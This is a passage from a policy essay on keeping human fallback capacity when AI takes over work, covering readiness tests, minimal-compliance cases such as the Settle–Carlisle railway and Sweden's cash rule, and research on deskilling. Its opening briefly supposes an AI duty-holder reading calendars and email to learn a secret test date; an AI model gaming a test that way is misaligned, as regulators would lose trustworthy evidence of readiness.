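An announced test measures whether the duty-holder can prepare for it. In the town, keeping the counter ready costs 5,000 units a year, but a duty-holder that knows the test date could in principle keep it ready for that week alone, for about 100 units. If the regulator draws the date at random, a duty-holder ready for only one week in 52 will almost certainly fail, and any fine above 5,000 units makes it cheaper to stay ready all year. The date has to stay secret, which is difficult if the duty-holder is an AI system that also manages the town's calendars and email.

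A duty-holder can raise its score by choosing what is tested, as much as by knowing when the test will happen. If the military had scored only the ships it activated in 2019, and left out the 22 that were already unfit, the result would have been 63.6% instead of 40.7%. Someone other than the duty-holder should therefore draw the sample from the whole list, and choose the circumstances of each attempt in the same way. Braham observes that a freedom such as free expression consists of many particular acts, like shouting a slogan in Whitehall or at Piccadilly Circus. Visits to a clerk also differ, since seeing one may be easy on a Tuesday morning and impossible on the day benefits are due.

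Duty-holders that report their own readiness may also get it wrong, and even unintentional errors can make the score useless. An audit found that the Navy's Military Sealift Command had not accurately reported the readiness of 15 reserve ships in fiscal years 2017 and 2018, according to Defense Daily's *IG Finds MSC Did Not Accurately Report Surge Sealift Vessel Readiness*.

A plan that nobody has tried is even weaker evidence. In 2018 the Navy told Congress that it would renew the reserve fleet by extending the lives of 31 ships, buying about 26 used ones and building new ones. DoD OIG found that by February 2025 the Navy and its partner agencies had extended the lives of six ships, bought seven and not started building any. The reasons included rising repair costs and a legal limit on buying foreign-built ships, but a regulator that accepted the plan as evidence would have done so for seven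 years. The Navy and U.S. Transportation Command also said that they reviewed the plan at least once a year, but could not produce documents to support this.

The easiest fault to overlook in a test is that people get help from the system they want to replace. A clerk who checks each decision against the automated system may score very well but not know how to decide without it. The dependence can be less direct, for instance when the system sorts the post, translates letters or decides which claims reach the clerk. Asking staff what they rely on will miss some of this, because people forget about tools that always work. The surest method is to disconnect the system for the length of the test and see what stops working.

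### A specification for one option

A hospital that uses AI for triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency, might have to stay able to run triage for a week without AI. The one-week figure is illustrative, and clinicians would have to set the real one.

| Term | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Option | Nurses triage every emergency patient for seven days without AI advice |
| Time | They start within two hours of an order, on a date that the regulator draws at random |
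| Success | They assess 95% of patients within 15 minutes of arrival, and underrate the urgency of no more than 5% |
| Cost | The week costs at most 10% more than usual, from money the hospital already holds |
| Know-how | Only staff on the ordinary rota take part, and nobody from the AI supplier helps |
| Simultaneous use | All hospitals in the district switch in the same week |
| Threshold | The chance of completing the week is at least 90% |

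Requiring the whole district to switch together stops hospitals from borrowing each other's nurses or sending patients to neighboring hospitals. A week is also much more demanding than a single shift because it contains 21 eight-hour shifts. If each shift succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the rest, the chance that all 21 succeed is only 81%. To raise that chance to 90%, each shift has to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

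The test must not endanger patients. The AI could keep running on a screen that the triage nurses can't see, while a senior nurse watches it and steps in if a patient is at risk. Each justified intervention would count as a failure. A panel of clinicians should judge the nurses' decisions afterwards without seeing the AI's ratings. If the hospital instead scored nurses by how often they agreed with the AI, they would lose marks for catching its mistakes.

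One successful week is weak evidence of a high success rate. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 90%, the regulator would need 29 successful weeks in a row, because a system that succeeds only 90% of the time has a 4.7% chance of such a run. The regulator could pool results from different districts if they are reasonably alike. But if only ten districts take part and all succeed, the true rate could still be as low as 74%, and the regulator would have to test more often or promise the public less.

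## What happens when a law requires an unpopular service to stay open?

Laws that resemble the two wordings have required railways, banks and telephone companies to keep services that fewer and fewer people used. Britain's procedure for closing a railway was based on how much the remaining passengers needed it. Sweden's law on cash sets a maximum distance between people's homes and a place to withdraw it, whether or not they want any. British Rail and the Swedish banks each complied with the wording of the law while the service got worse.

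### The Settle to Carlisle railway

The line from Settle to Carlisle runs for 72 miles through the hills of northern England and has carried passengers since 1876. By the 1980s, British Rail, the state railway that owned the line, wanted to close it. Under the Transport Act 1962, British Rail had to publish its proposal, and if anyone objected, a committee representing transport users reported to the minister on the hardship that closure would cause. The minister then made the decision and could also consider social and economic factors, according to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament.

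The committee could take evidence of hardship only from people who used the line, or from their representatives. Someone who had stopped taking the train because it no longer ran at a useful time had no hardship to report. Neither did people in the villages whose stations British Rail had closed in 1970. An operator that wanted to close a line therefore had a reason to lose its passengers first, and critics called the practice "closure by stealth".

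Until May 1982, three expresses a day between Nottingham and Glasgow used the line each way from Monday to Saturday, and one on Sundays. On 17 May, British Rail moved them to another route and replaced them with two trains a day each way between Leeds and Carlisle, with none on Sundays. The morning train from Carlisle reached Leeds at 12.48, three minutes after the London train had left. In May 1983, British Rail retimed it to meet a later London train, which left day trippers only two and a half hours in Leeds. British Rail also raised the price of the cheap day return to Leeds, which had been the line's most popular ticket, by 50%, then settled for 30% after objections. It gave notice of the closure in November 1983.

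Members of Parliament set out this history in a debate in March 1984 (Hansard, 1984). John Watson, whose constituency contained much of the line, read from a paper that British Rail's executives had discussed in January 1982. According to the paper, there was general agreement on closure, and the proposal should stay confidential until the expresses had moved. If it came out earlier, the law might bar the move until the whole closure procedure was over.

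British Rail replied that it had moved the expresses for commercial reasons, including a significant saving in rolling stock. Its chairman, Bob Reid, did not deny that the paper was genuine, but told Watson that the executives had asked for further studies and decided on closure only afterwards. In Yorkshire Television's *Northern Line* (1985), Ron Cotton, British Rail's project manager for the line, denied any deliberate policy of running it down.

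The paper and the reply can both be true, since British Rail may have moved the expresses to save money and also kept quiet about closure so that the law couldn't stop it. Whatever the motive, the move meant that passengers from Nottingham and Glasgow no longer used the line when the committee heard from its users. The paper does not establish that anyone made the Leeds timetable inconvenient on purpose, since a railway short of trains might have drawn up the same one.

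British Rail's use of the line as a spare route gives more direct evidence of motive. It had been sending trains that way whenever the main west-coast route was shut, and it forecast at least 20 Sunday closures a year on that route. In March 1984, while the authorities were still deciding whether anyone needed the line, British Rail decided to stop these diversions except in emergencies. The *Yorkshire Post*, which one member quoted in the debate, reported that British Rail admitted making the change to strengthen its case for closure.

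British Rail had also asked Cotton to earn as much as possible from the line while it stayed open. He introduced cheap fares and then more trains, and journeys rose from 93,000 in 1983 to 450,000 by 1989, according to the film archive's notes on Yorkshire Television's documentary. On 11 April 1989 the transport secretary, Paul Channon, refused consent for the closure, although he had leaned towards granting it the year before. He explained in Hansard (1989) that revenue was about 40% higher than in the previous year. Cotton had expected replacing the Ribblehead Viaduct to cost £6 million, but trial repairs had suggested that it could be mended for much less than British Rail had thought.

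The 1983 figure was therefore a very poor guide to how many people would use a better service. It is harder to say how much of the growth came from the fares, the extra trains or the campaign to save the line. Some people came because they thought the line was about to close, and an interviewee in the BBC's *Settle-Carlisle line thriving 30 years on after closure threat* remembers "a sort of closing down sale". But farewell trips cannot explain the 1.2 million journeys a year that people were making on the line three decades later.

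British Rail was not responsible for all of the earlier decline. In 1962, the London to Glasgow express took almost nine hours by this route and seven hours and 20 minutes by the west coast route. Many passengers would have preferred the faster route however well British Rail had run the slower one.

The 1962 Act protected the line from closure but left British Rail free to change the timetable, and the timetable change of May 1982 did most of the damage. If the law had also required three trains a day in each direction, with connections at Leeds, British Rail would have needed permission for that change while the expresses still had passengers who could object.

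### Parliamentary trains

Operators can also exploit this freedom without applying to close a line. Formal closure takes time and money and may fail, so on some routes running almost no trains is cheaper. The British call such a minimal service, which exists mainly to meet a legal requirement, a parliamentary train.

The name comes from the Railway Regulation Act of 1844, which required companies to run at least one train a day in each direction on every line for poorer passengers. The trains had to average at least 12 miles an hour including stops, have carriages protected from the weather, and charge no more than a penny a mile. The Act let the companies choose the times, and they complied reluctantly, often running the trains at inconvenient hours.

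The modern version can be much sparser. Denton, near Manchester, has only one train a week in each direction, on Saturday mornings. The train to Stockport starts from Stalybridge at 08:30 and the return train leaves Stockport at 09:04, so a shopper from Denton has less than half an hour in Stockport or must wait a week for the next train back. Suppose she needs to set out at a random time between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. on any day, and can wait up to two hours for a train. An hourly service would always suit her, but one train a week would suit her in only two of the 112 possible hours, or less than 2% of the time. Between West Ealing and West Ruislip, the operator has met its obligation since late 2022 with a bus that runs one way on Wednesdays.

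A legal duty to keep a railway line open is a kind of availability rule, because it applies whether or not anyone travels. The operator no longer has a reason to drive passengers away to justify closing the line. But if the law doesn't say how often trains must run, the operator can still save money by cutting the service to the minimum that counts as open.

A parliamentary train is nearly useless for getting to work, but it may be worth running to keep a route available for later. Some of these trains also keep drivers familiar with track that other trains need when their usual route is blocked. Until 2018, the Halton Curve, a short link between Chester and Runcorn, had a single one-way train on summer Saturdays. Full services returned in May 2019, which might have been much harder to arrange if the link had closed. By contrast, the Croxley Green branch near Watford lost its one remaining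 train in 1996 to what was supposed to be a temporary closure. The train never returned, and the branch closed permanently in 2003.

Strict closure rules also make operators wary of starting anything new. British Rail risked being unable to withdraw a new service if it failed, and Parliament recognised that this discouraged useful experiments. A 1981 Act allowed British Rail to end experimental services immediately. A mandate that makes options hard to close may need a similar exception, or duty-holders will avoid opening new ones.

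### Sweden's 25 kilometres

Sweden's rule on cash is closer to a measure of practical availability because it sets numerical limits. No more than 0.3% of the population may live over 25 kilometres from the nearest place to withdraw cash, and no more than 1.22% may live that far from a place where shops can deposit their takings. The large banks have to meet both limits, however few people use cash.

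The rule was severely tested in 2025. In the middle of the year, Bankomat, which runs the banks' cash machines, took over filling them from a security firm, and the change went badly. According to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026), up to 30% of Bankomat's withdrawal and deposit machines were out of service at times between May and September, and some counties had only one or a few working machines. Yet the supervisor found that the banks had met the withdrawal target throughout.

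The banks complied partly because supermarkets count as withdrawal points. In December 2025, shops in the ICA chain made up almost 41% of the withdrawal points the banks relied on. Only customers of ICA Banken or Swedbank can withdraw cash there, and only if staff think there is enough in the till. If a resident banks elsewhere and her nearest withdrawal point is an ICA shop, the statistics count her as served even though she can't withdraw cash there.

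Distance also doesn't measure capacity, because a city meets the requirement whether it has one working machine or a hundred. The supervisor calculated that the banks could remove 838 machines from Sweden's three largest cities and still comply. People would badly need those machines if card payments failed and everyone wanted cash in the same week.

The banks missed the target for deposits in July 2025. The supervisor passed the case to Finansinspektionen, the financial regulator, which dropped it because there was no national shortage on the day after the incident or when the case arrived. A breach that ends before anyone investigates it costs the banks nothing, so they have little reason to spend money preventing short failures.

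The rule seems to affect what banks do in places where it is hard to meet. Four northern counties contain 80% of the people who live beyond the 25 kilometres. According to Riksbank figures, these counties have lost a smaller share of their withdrawal and deposit points than the rest of the country, and some have gained points. This is consistent with banks keeping the points that counted towards the target and closing those that didn't. The comparison is not conclusive, because remote areas differ from cities in other ways that could affect demand for cash.

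The machines failed because of a botched change of contractor, and Swedes had mostly moved to cards and phones years earlier. Nothing in the episode suggests that the banks were trying to discourage people from using cash. The distance rule gives them no reason to discourage customers, although they still save money when fewer people use cash. It does encourage them to meet the requirement as cheaply as possible, and a supermarket till costs less than a cash machine.

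The Riksbank wants the authorities to tighten the definition of a withdrawal point. A point would have to serve more than the customers of particular banks, open at reasonable hours and be able to supply cash to those who need it. Banks could count a point only if they had a contract with whoever runs it.

Being able to withdraw cash is of little use if nobody accepts it. In December 2025 the Swedish government proposed requiring grocers and pharmacies to take cash, with some exceptions. The Riksbank supported this and suggested adding staffed petrol stations, since fuel matters in a crisis. All the major chains with staffed stations already accept cash, so the Riksbank expected the duty to cost them little. Now is a good time to impose such a duty, because the shops still have the tills, the change and the staff who know how to use them. If they gave those up, it would be expensive to start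 taking cash again.

### "No cash" signs in the European Union

The EU is debating the same duty on a larger scale. In June 2023 the European Commission proposed a regulation on cash as legal tender, alongside one to create a digital euro, an electronic form of central bank money. Shops would have had to accept cash unless they put up a "no cash" sign, but most could not have used a sign to refuse the digital euro. The usual explanation is that a new form of money needs wide acceptance to get started, while cash already has it. Under that reasoning, the law gives more protection to an option people don't use yet than to one they are ceasing to use.

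Campaigners for cash objected, and both bodies that must approve the law sided with them. The member states want to ban the signs wherever the customer and the seller meet in person. Parliament also wants to ban them, but would allow cashless vending machines as long as people could still pay for essential services. The text that Parliament's economic committee approved would also require governments to guarantee access to cash and assess it regularly, with particular attention to elderly, poor and unbanked people, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Euro*.

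The two bodies began negotiating in July 2026, as Cyprus Mail's *Europe’s digital euro* (2026) reports, and hoped to finish by the end of the year. A session of more than 14 hours ended without a deal at 4:30 in the morning on 19 November. According to ANSA's *Sull'euro digitale trattative Ue nella notte, ma ancora fumata nera*, they still disagreed about whether people under foreign sanctions could use the digital euro and how to divide its costs between banks and shops. Minfin's *ЄЦБ переглянув терміни запуску цифрового євро* (2026) also reports a dispute over whether one person may hold several accounts, and says talks were expected to resume in December. ABC Color's *El BCE comenzará la prueba piloto del euro digital* (2026) reported on 2 December that the negotiators were still aiming to finish by the end of the year. The cash rules are part of the same package, so they were not yet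 law in early December, even though both sides agreed on banning the signs.

Most shops take cash without being forced to. The European Central Bank found in 2026 that 92% of companies selling in physical locations accepted it, up from 90% in 2024. According to The Brussels Times, the survey covered 8,205 companies in 21 countries, and a quarter of companies had taken steps to promote digital payment, such as investing in cashless tills or reducing the number of tills that accept cash. A supermarket that takes cash at only one till in ten still counts towards the 92%, even if customers have to queue for a long time to use that till.

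Those missing tills could be suppressing demand for cash, but the shops could equally be following their customers. Cards accounted for 45% of payments at physical locations in 2026 and cash for 44%, the first time cards had led, according to EconoTimes' *Cards overtake cash in euro area shops for first time, ECB says* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *European businesses balance digital boom with physical money* reports that the number of cash machines in the euro area fell by about 13% in five years, and links this to both declining use and banks cutting costs. Each of these changes can cause the others. People who have trouble finding a machine carry less cash, shops take in less of it and close tills, and banks can then more easily justify removing another machine. Totals for the whole euro area can't show which change came first.

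People value being able to pay in cash more than their own payments would suggest. In a 2024 ECB study, 62% of consumers called this option very important. A rule based on how often people use cash would miss some of the demand for the option.

The UK's rules are based on local need. Since September 2024, the Financial Conduct Authority has required the large banks and building societies to assess access to cash in an area when a branch or machine is due to close, or when residents ask. If they find a significant gap, they must fill it, for instance with a shared banking hub. This could catch problems that the Swedish rule misses, such as a crowded city district with one machine. But the outcome depends on how the assessor judges need. If recent withdrawals count heavily, an area where the machines have been unreliable will appear to need fewer of them, which is the same problem as in the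 Settle to Carlisle case. The number of residents, their incomes and the distance to the next machine are safer evidence, because a bank can't reduce them by providing a bad service.

### Telephone lines in California

California requires certain companies, known as carriers of last resort, to provide basic telephone service to anyone in their territory who asks for it. AT&T, the largest of them, applied in March 2023 to be released from this duty in much of its territory. It argued that most customers had moved to mobile phones and internet calling, and that maintaining an old copper network for the few who remained was wasteful. Many rural residents objected that their mobile signal was poor and that a copper line keeps working in a power cut. The state's Public Utilities Commission rejected the application in June 2024 and opened a review of the rules.

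A carrier of last resort must serve a road even if only one customer remains, so AT&T could not escape the duty by losing customers. But the loss of customers became its main argument for changing the duty. A provider bound by an availability rule may therefore still gain from suppressing demand if it expects lawmakers or regulators to weigh the number of users when they reconsider the rule. The incentive is weaker than under the British closure procedure, because the benefit is uncertain and may be years away.

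Critics accused AT&T of driving customers off its copper lines by neglecting them. This is plausible, since someone who waits a week for a repair may well cancel. But landlines also lost customers to mobile phones in places where the lines worked well, so the decline alone is not evidence of neglect. The totals combine customers who left in frustration with those who no longer needed a landline. A better test would compare districts with similar mobile coverage, prices and incomes but different repair times. If the districts with slow repairs lost customers faster, neglect probably explains part of the difference.

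California's duty covers telephone service, not copper wire, so a carrier may meet it with fibre or another technology. The carrier can therefore replace an expensive network with a cheaper one, which is sensible as long as the replacement does what people relied on the old one to do. A fibre line without a battery stops working in a blackout, so it is not an equivalent service for a household that needs to call an ambulance during one.

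## How fast do unused skills fade?

The skills of clerks who no longer assess claims by hand are harder to check than a little-used telephone line, which an engineer can test and repair. Experienced clerks may lose the ability, which researchers call deskilling. New clerks may never acquire it, because the automated system does the work they would have learned from. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on generative AI, calls this never-skilling. Clerks may also give up sooner on difficult claims, including ones they could have finished. Clerks who have lost the skill may regain it, since relearning usually takes less time than learning did.

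Discussions of AI often confuse deskilling with never-skilling, but the two call for different tests. Retesting the same clerks every year can reveal deskilling but not never-skilling, because a clerk who never learned the skill has no earlier, higher score. A clerk who gives up on a test may know as much as one who passes. Relearning helps only if the mandate allows enough time for it.

### What disuse does to a trained skill

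The problem is older than AI. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021) notes that soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real, and that people who run automated systems may rarely need their manual skills.

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 189 results from 53 articles on people who had learned a skill and then stopped practising it. They measured the loss in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely people's scores differ:

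d = (average score after the gap − average score at the end of training) ÷ standard deviation

A d of −1 is therefore a loss of one standard deviation. The table leaves out gaps of less than a day, which caused almost no loss.

| Time without practice | Average loss, in standard deviations | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 days | 1.01 | 89 |
| 8–14 days | 1.52 | 13 |
| 15–28 days | 0.93 | 19 |
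| 29–90 days | 0.65 | 33 |
| 91–180 days | 1.39 | 7 |
| 181–365 days | 1.03 | 11 |
| Over a year | 1.27 | 3 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 1.27 means that the average person later did worse than about 90% of people had at the end of training. It does not mean that people had forgotten everything.

The losses don't rise steadily with time. People seem to have lost less after two months than after a week, probably because each row combines different studies of different tasks. No group of people was tested at every interval. Only three results cover more than a year, and 88% of the results came from laboratories, where people typically learn an unfamiliar task and then stop. They had much less practice than a clerk with 20 years' experience.

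Cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, showed an average loss of 1.15, compared with 0.75 for physical tasks. The loss was 1.00 when researchers scored accuracy and 0.32 when they scored speed. It was much larger when the test conditions differed from those of training (2.07 against 0.94), though only four results support the 2.07 figure.

A newer meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. It estimates that people who stopped practicing lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. An out-of-practice clerk may therefore work at nearly the old pace but make more mistakes, and an inspector who only timed the queue would miss the decline.

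Losses may be smaller in ordinary jobs. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* pooled 111 results from research relevant to workplace training and found an average loss of 0.38, with no clear linear relationship to how long the skills went unused.

How much these losses would reduce practical availability depends on how demanding the test is. Suppose clerks' scores follow a bell curve and disuse lowers every score by the same amount. The table applies three of the average losses to an easy standard, which 95% of clerks meet when in practice, and a hard one, which 70% meet.

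| Average loss | Pass the easy standard | Pass the hard standard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 70% |
| 0.38 (workplace training) | 90% | 56% |
| 0.75 (physical tasks) | 81% | 41% |
| 1.15 (cognitive tasks) | 69% | 27% |

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots are a better guide to how experts' skills fade, because they have worked with automation for decades. In the 2014 study *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner of NASA and three colleagues put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and switched off the automation in stages. The pilots first flew by hand while still following the computer's instructions. They then had to work out what to do from their instruments and, in the last stage, keep track of their position in their heads.

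Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that the pilots still scanned their instruments and controlled the aircraft well, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that hand flying requires, such as knowing where the aircraft was without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the aircraft's position was "flat-out intellectual work". He and his colleagues thought that keeping these skills might depend on how actively pilots followed the flight while the automation was flying.

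The study had only 16 pilots and no scores from earlier in their careers, so it cannot show how much skill any of them had lost. But the contrast between their manual and cognitive skills fits the difference between physical and cognitive tasks in the meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues. This is a concern for the benefits office, where nearly all the work is cognitive. A clerk who still types quickly and knows every form may no longer be able to tell which facts decide a claim.

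### Doctors who had AI for three months

The best-known evidence that AI weakens experts' skills comes from four Polish clinics that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and a random schedule determined which days it was on.

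The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

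Only the choice of days on which doctors used AI was random. The main comparison is between two periods, and the software was not the only thing that changed between them. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed, and the doctors were busier. Detection rates also fell most at the clinics where they had started highest, which could partly be chance, since an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three.

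The detection rate with AI raises the same doubt. When the doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If the difference was real, either the doctors' own performance fell by more than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

In a letter to the journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted that something had changed but called it "skill reallocation". They argued that when a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend more to others, and that this shift is unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve what people need when the tool is missing or wrong. In a reply printed alongside the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses,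 not to settle the question.

Later studies have not found the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted how many examinations found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
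|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss close to the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any deskilling among them may have worn off. The average for the whole final period could also hide an early dip.

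*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one hospital in Japan for three years after it put AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the other rooms did not decline. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, points out that doctors working without AI found more large adenomas, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The overall adenoma rate may therefore not reflect differences in the findings that matter most to patients.

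*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a 2026 survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. But *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the research on physicians and concludes that it does not establish how large or lasting any loss is.

The doctors in all three countries also kept doing colonoscopies throughout, so their position is very different from that of a clerk who hasn't assessed a claim for five years. A change within three months, after an average of almost 28 years in medicine, looks more like a lapse of attention than forgetting. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it.

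### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether brief help from AI affects how people work without it afterwards. In three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, one group worked through a series of problems with a chatbot that had the answers, and the other worked without it. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave both groups the same three problems. People could skip a problem without penalty, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

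| Final three problems | People analysed | Solved (AI / no AI) | Skipped (AI / no AI) | Solved, of those attempted (AI / no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 71% / 83% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 79% / 83% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 83% / 90% |

The AI groups solved fewer problems, by 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations. The last column shows the share of attempted problems that were solved, which helps separate ability from persistence. People who had used AI gave up more often, but they also did worse on the problems they attempted, so giving up explains only part of the gap.

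The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the chatbot could reach three by copying its answers, so more people who were bad at fractions stayed in the AI group. The second experiment selected people using a test they took before getting any help, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

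Participants in the second experiment also reported how they had used the chatbot. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who asked for hints or explanations solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the group that never had a chatbot. This suggests that hints are safer, but people chose how to use the chatbot, and those who chose hints may have been more diligent to begin with. The remaining 12%, who said they had ignored the chatbot, solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group without one. This is some evidence that the groups already differed, since a chatbot people didn't use is unlikely to have improved their results.

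These people had not lost a skill in 15 minutes. The AI group got less practice than the group without AI, which is closer to never-skilling than to losing a skill, and may also have come to expect quick answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that unaided work feels harder to people who have just seen a machine do it in seconds, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. They tested everyone immediately, so the effect might have disappeared by the next day.

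### When help with a task also teaches it

The clearest evidence of never-skilling comes from schools. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a randomised field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Some practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot, some with a tutor designed to make them work through each problem, and some without AI. The unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the guided tutor by 127%. In the exam, which everyone took without AI, students who had used the unrestricted chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, a loss that could not be seen in their practice scores. Students who had used the guided tutor did no worse than those who had practised without AI.

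Adults learning a trade can be affected too. *When AI performs, what remains?* reports a randomised study of 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library, in which those with AI averaged about 50% on a later quiz and those without it 67%. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was removed. That comparison is weaker because people who ask for help may already find the puzzles harder.

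In other experiments, by contrast, people who had used AI kept some advantage when working without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI scored higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and, by a smaller margin, a week later. The gains lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI on a task kept some of their advantage when they answered questions about it unaided, though the questions came immediately afterwards and concerned the same task. Tsipursky describes a field study that suggested inexperienced employees retained what they had learned with AI's help.

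An AI system can teach people a skill or do the work that would have given them practice. A trainee clerk who reads the system's reasons and checks them against the file may learn faster than one with no system, but a trainee who only approves its decisions gets very little practice in making them.

### How much faster is relearning?

Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, published the first measurements of relearning in 1885. He memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and timed how long he took to memorise them again. Psychologists call the result savings:

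savings = 1 − (time to relearn ÷ time to learn at first)

When Ebbinghaus relearned lists of meaningless syllables after a month, he still saved about a fifth of the time he had first needed to learn them. Meaningless syllables are unusually easy to forget, so people relearning a job that makes sense to them should save more. Arthur and colleagues note that armed forces rely on this when they call up reservists, expecting them to need only limited refresher training.

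Whether relearning keeps an option available depends on the deadline. If a clerk originally needed 40 weeks of training and relearning saves 50% of that time, she needs another 20 weeks. To be ready within 30 days, she would need to save about 89%. A new clerk needs the full 40 weeks. An office of previously trained clerks and an office of new ones could therefore do equally badly on the first day of a test, although the first could recover in half the time.

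Relearning can also distort the test. *Procedural skill retention and decay* warns researchers to separate what people have retained from what they relearn during the test. A clerk who gets half her claims wrong on Monday but nearly all of them right by Friday has a respectable average for the week, even though half of Monday's claimants got the wrong decision. If the mandate requires the service to work at once, the regulator should score the first day separately.

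### What follows for losses over years

Multiplying the loss from a short experiment does not give a reliable yearly figure. If every chatbot session lowered people's scores by 6 percentage points, as in the second fractions experiment, someone who started at 77% would be unable to solve any fractions after 13 sessions. The loss may build up over repeated sessions, because people who find it harder to work unaided let the chatbot do more and so practise less. It may also level off, or disappear after a night's sleep.

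The longest study of AI and learning is about never-skilling. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises this working paper, which followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After the students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. The paper also estimates longer-run losses in entrance exams. The students were not assigned to AI at random, so other differences between users and non-users could explain part of this. But the pattern matches Bastani's randomised experiment, which makes it more likely that the harm lasts.

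The evidence for experts differs depending on whether they stop using a skill completely. In Japan, doctors who kept doing the work, partly without AI, showed no decline over three years. Based on older research, people who stop altogether are likely to become substantially less accurate within a year, especially in work that depends on judgement. Long experience probably slows this loss, since earlier reviews rated practice beyond basic proficiency as the most important protection. Arthur and colleagues found that such practice made little difference, but few of their studies had recorded how much of it people had done. No study here tested experts after five or ten years without using a skill, so any estimate for that long a gap would be a guess.

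Never-skilling could matter more over that length of time, because it doesn't require anyone to forget. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) argues that when AI displaces practice, its users' output hides the harm, which appears years later. Suppose a tenth of the town's clerks leave each year, at random, and every replacement learns only to approve the automated system's decisions. After five years, 59% of the staff will have assessed claims by hand, and after ten years, 35%. These figures don't include what the office loses as an organisation when clerks leave. If the regulator retests only the clerks who have been there from the start, their scores could stay high for all ten years.

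## How do organisations and institutions lose the ability to reverse a decision?

An office can lose the ability to assess claims by hand even if every clerk remembers how and a manual lists everything the work requires. The clerks still need doctors who will write medical reports, someone who can find old files, a supervisor who knows which cases to question, and a tribunal that is used to reading a clerk's reasons.

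While an office is operating, its staff notice within days if a supplier closes and find another, and when a clerk leaves, her colleagues train the next one. Once the office stops work, nobody notices these losses, and they add up. If the work depends on twelve people and suppliers, each with a 5% chance of disappearing in any year, then after five years each has a 77% chance of still being there, but there is only about a 5% chance that all twelve are. Restarting the work would, on average, require replacing nearly three of them at once, with fewer experienced people left to train replacements.

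### How fast factories forget

Factories provide the best measurements, because managers record how many hours of work go into each ship or aircraft. Those hours usually fall as the workforce gains experience. The traditional model of this "learning curve" counts everything the factory has ever made as experience, so experience can only grow. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple allowed it to fade:

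E(t) = δ × E(t−1) + q(t−1)

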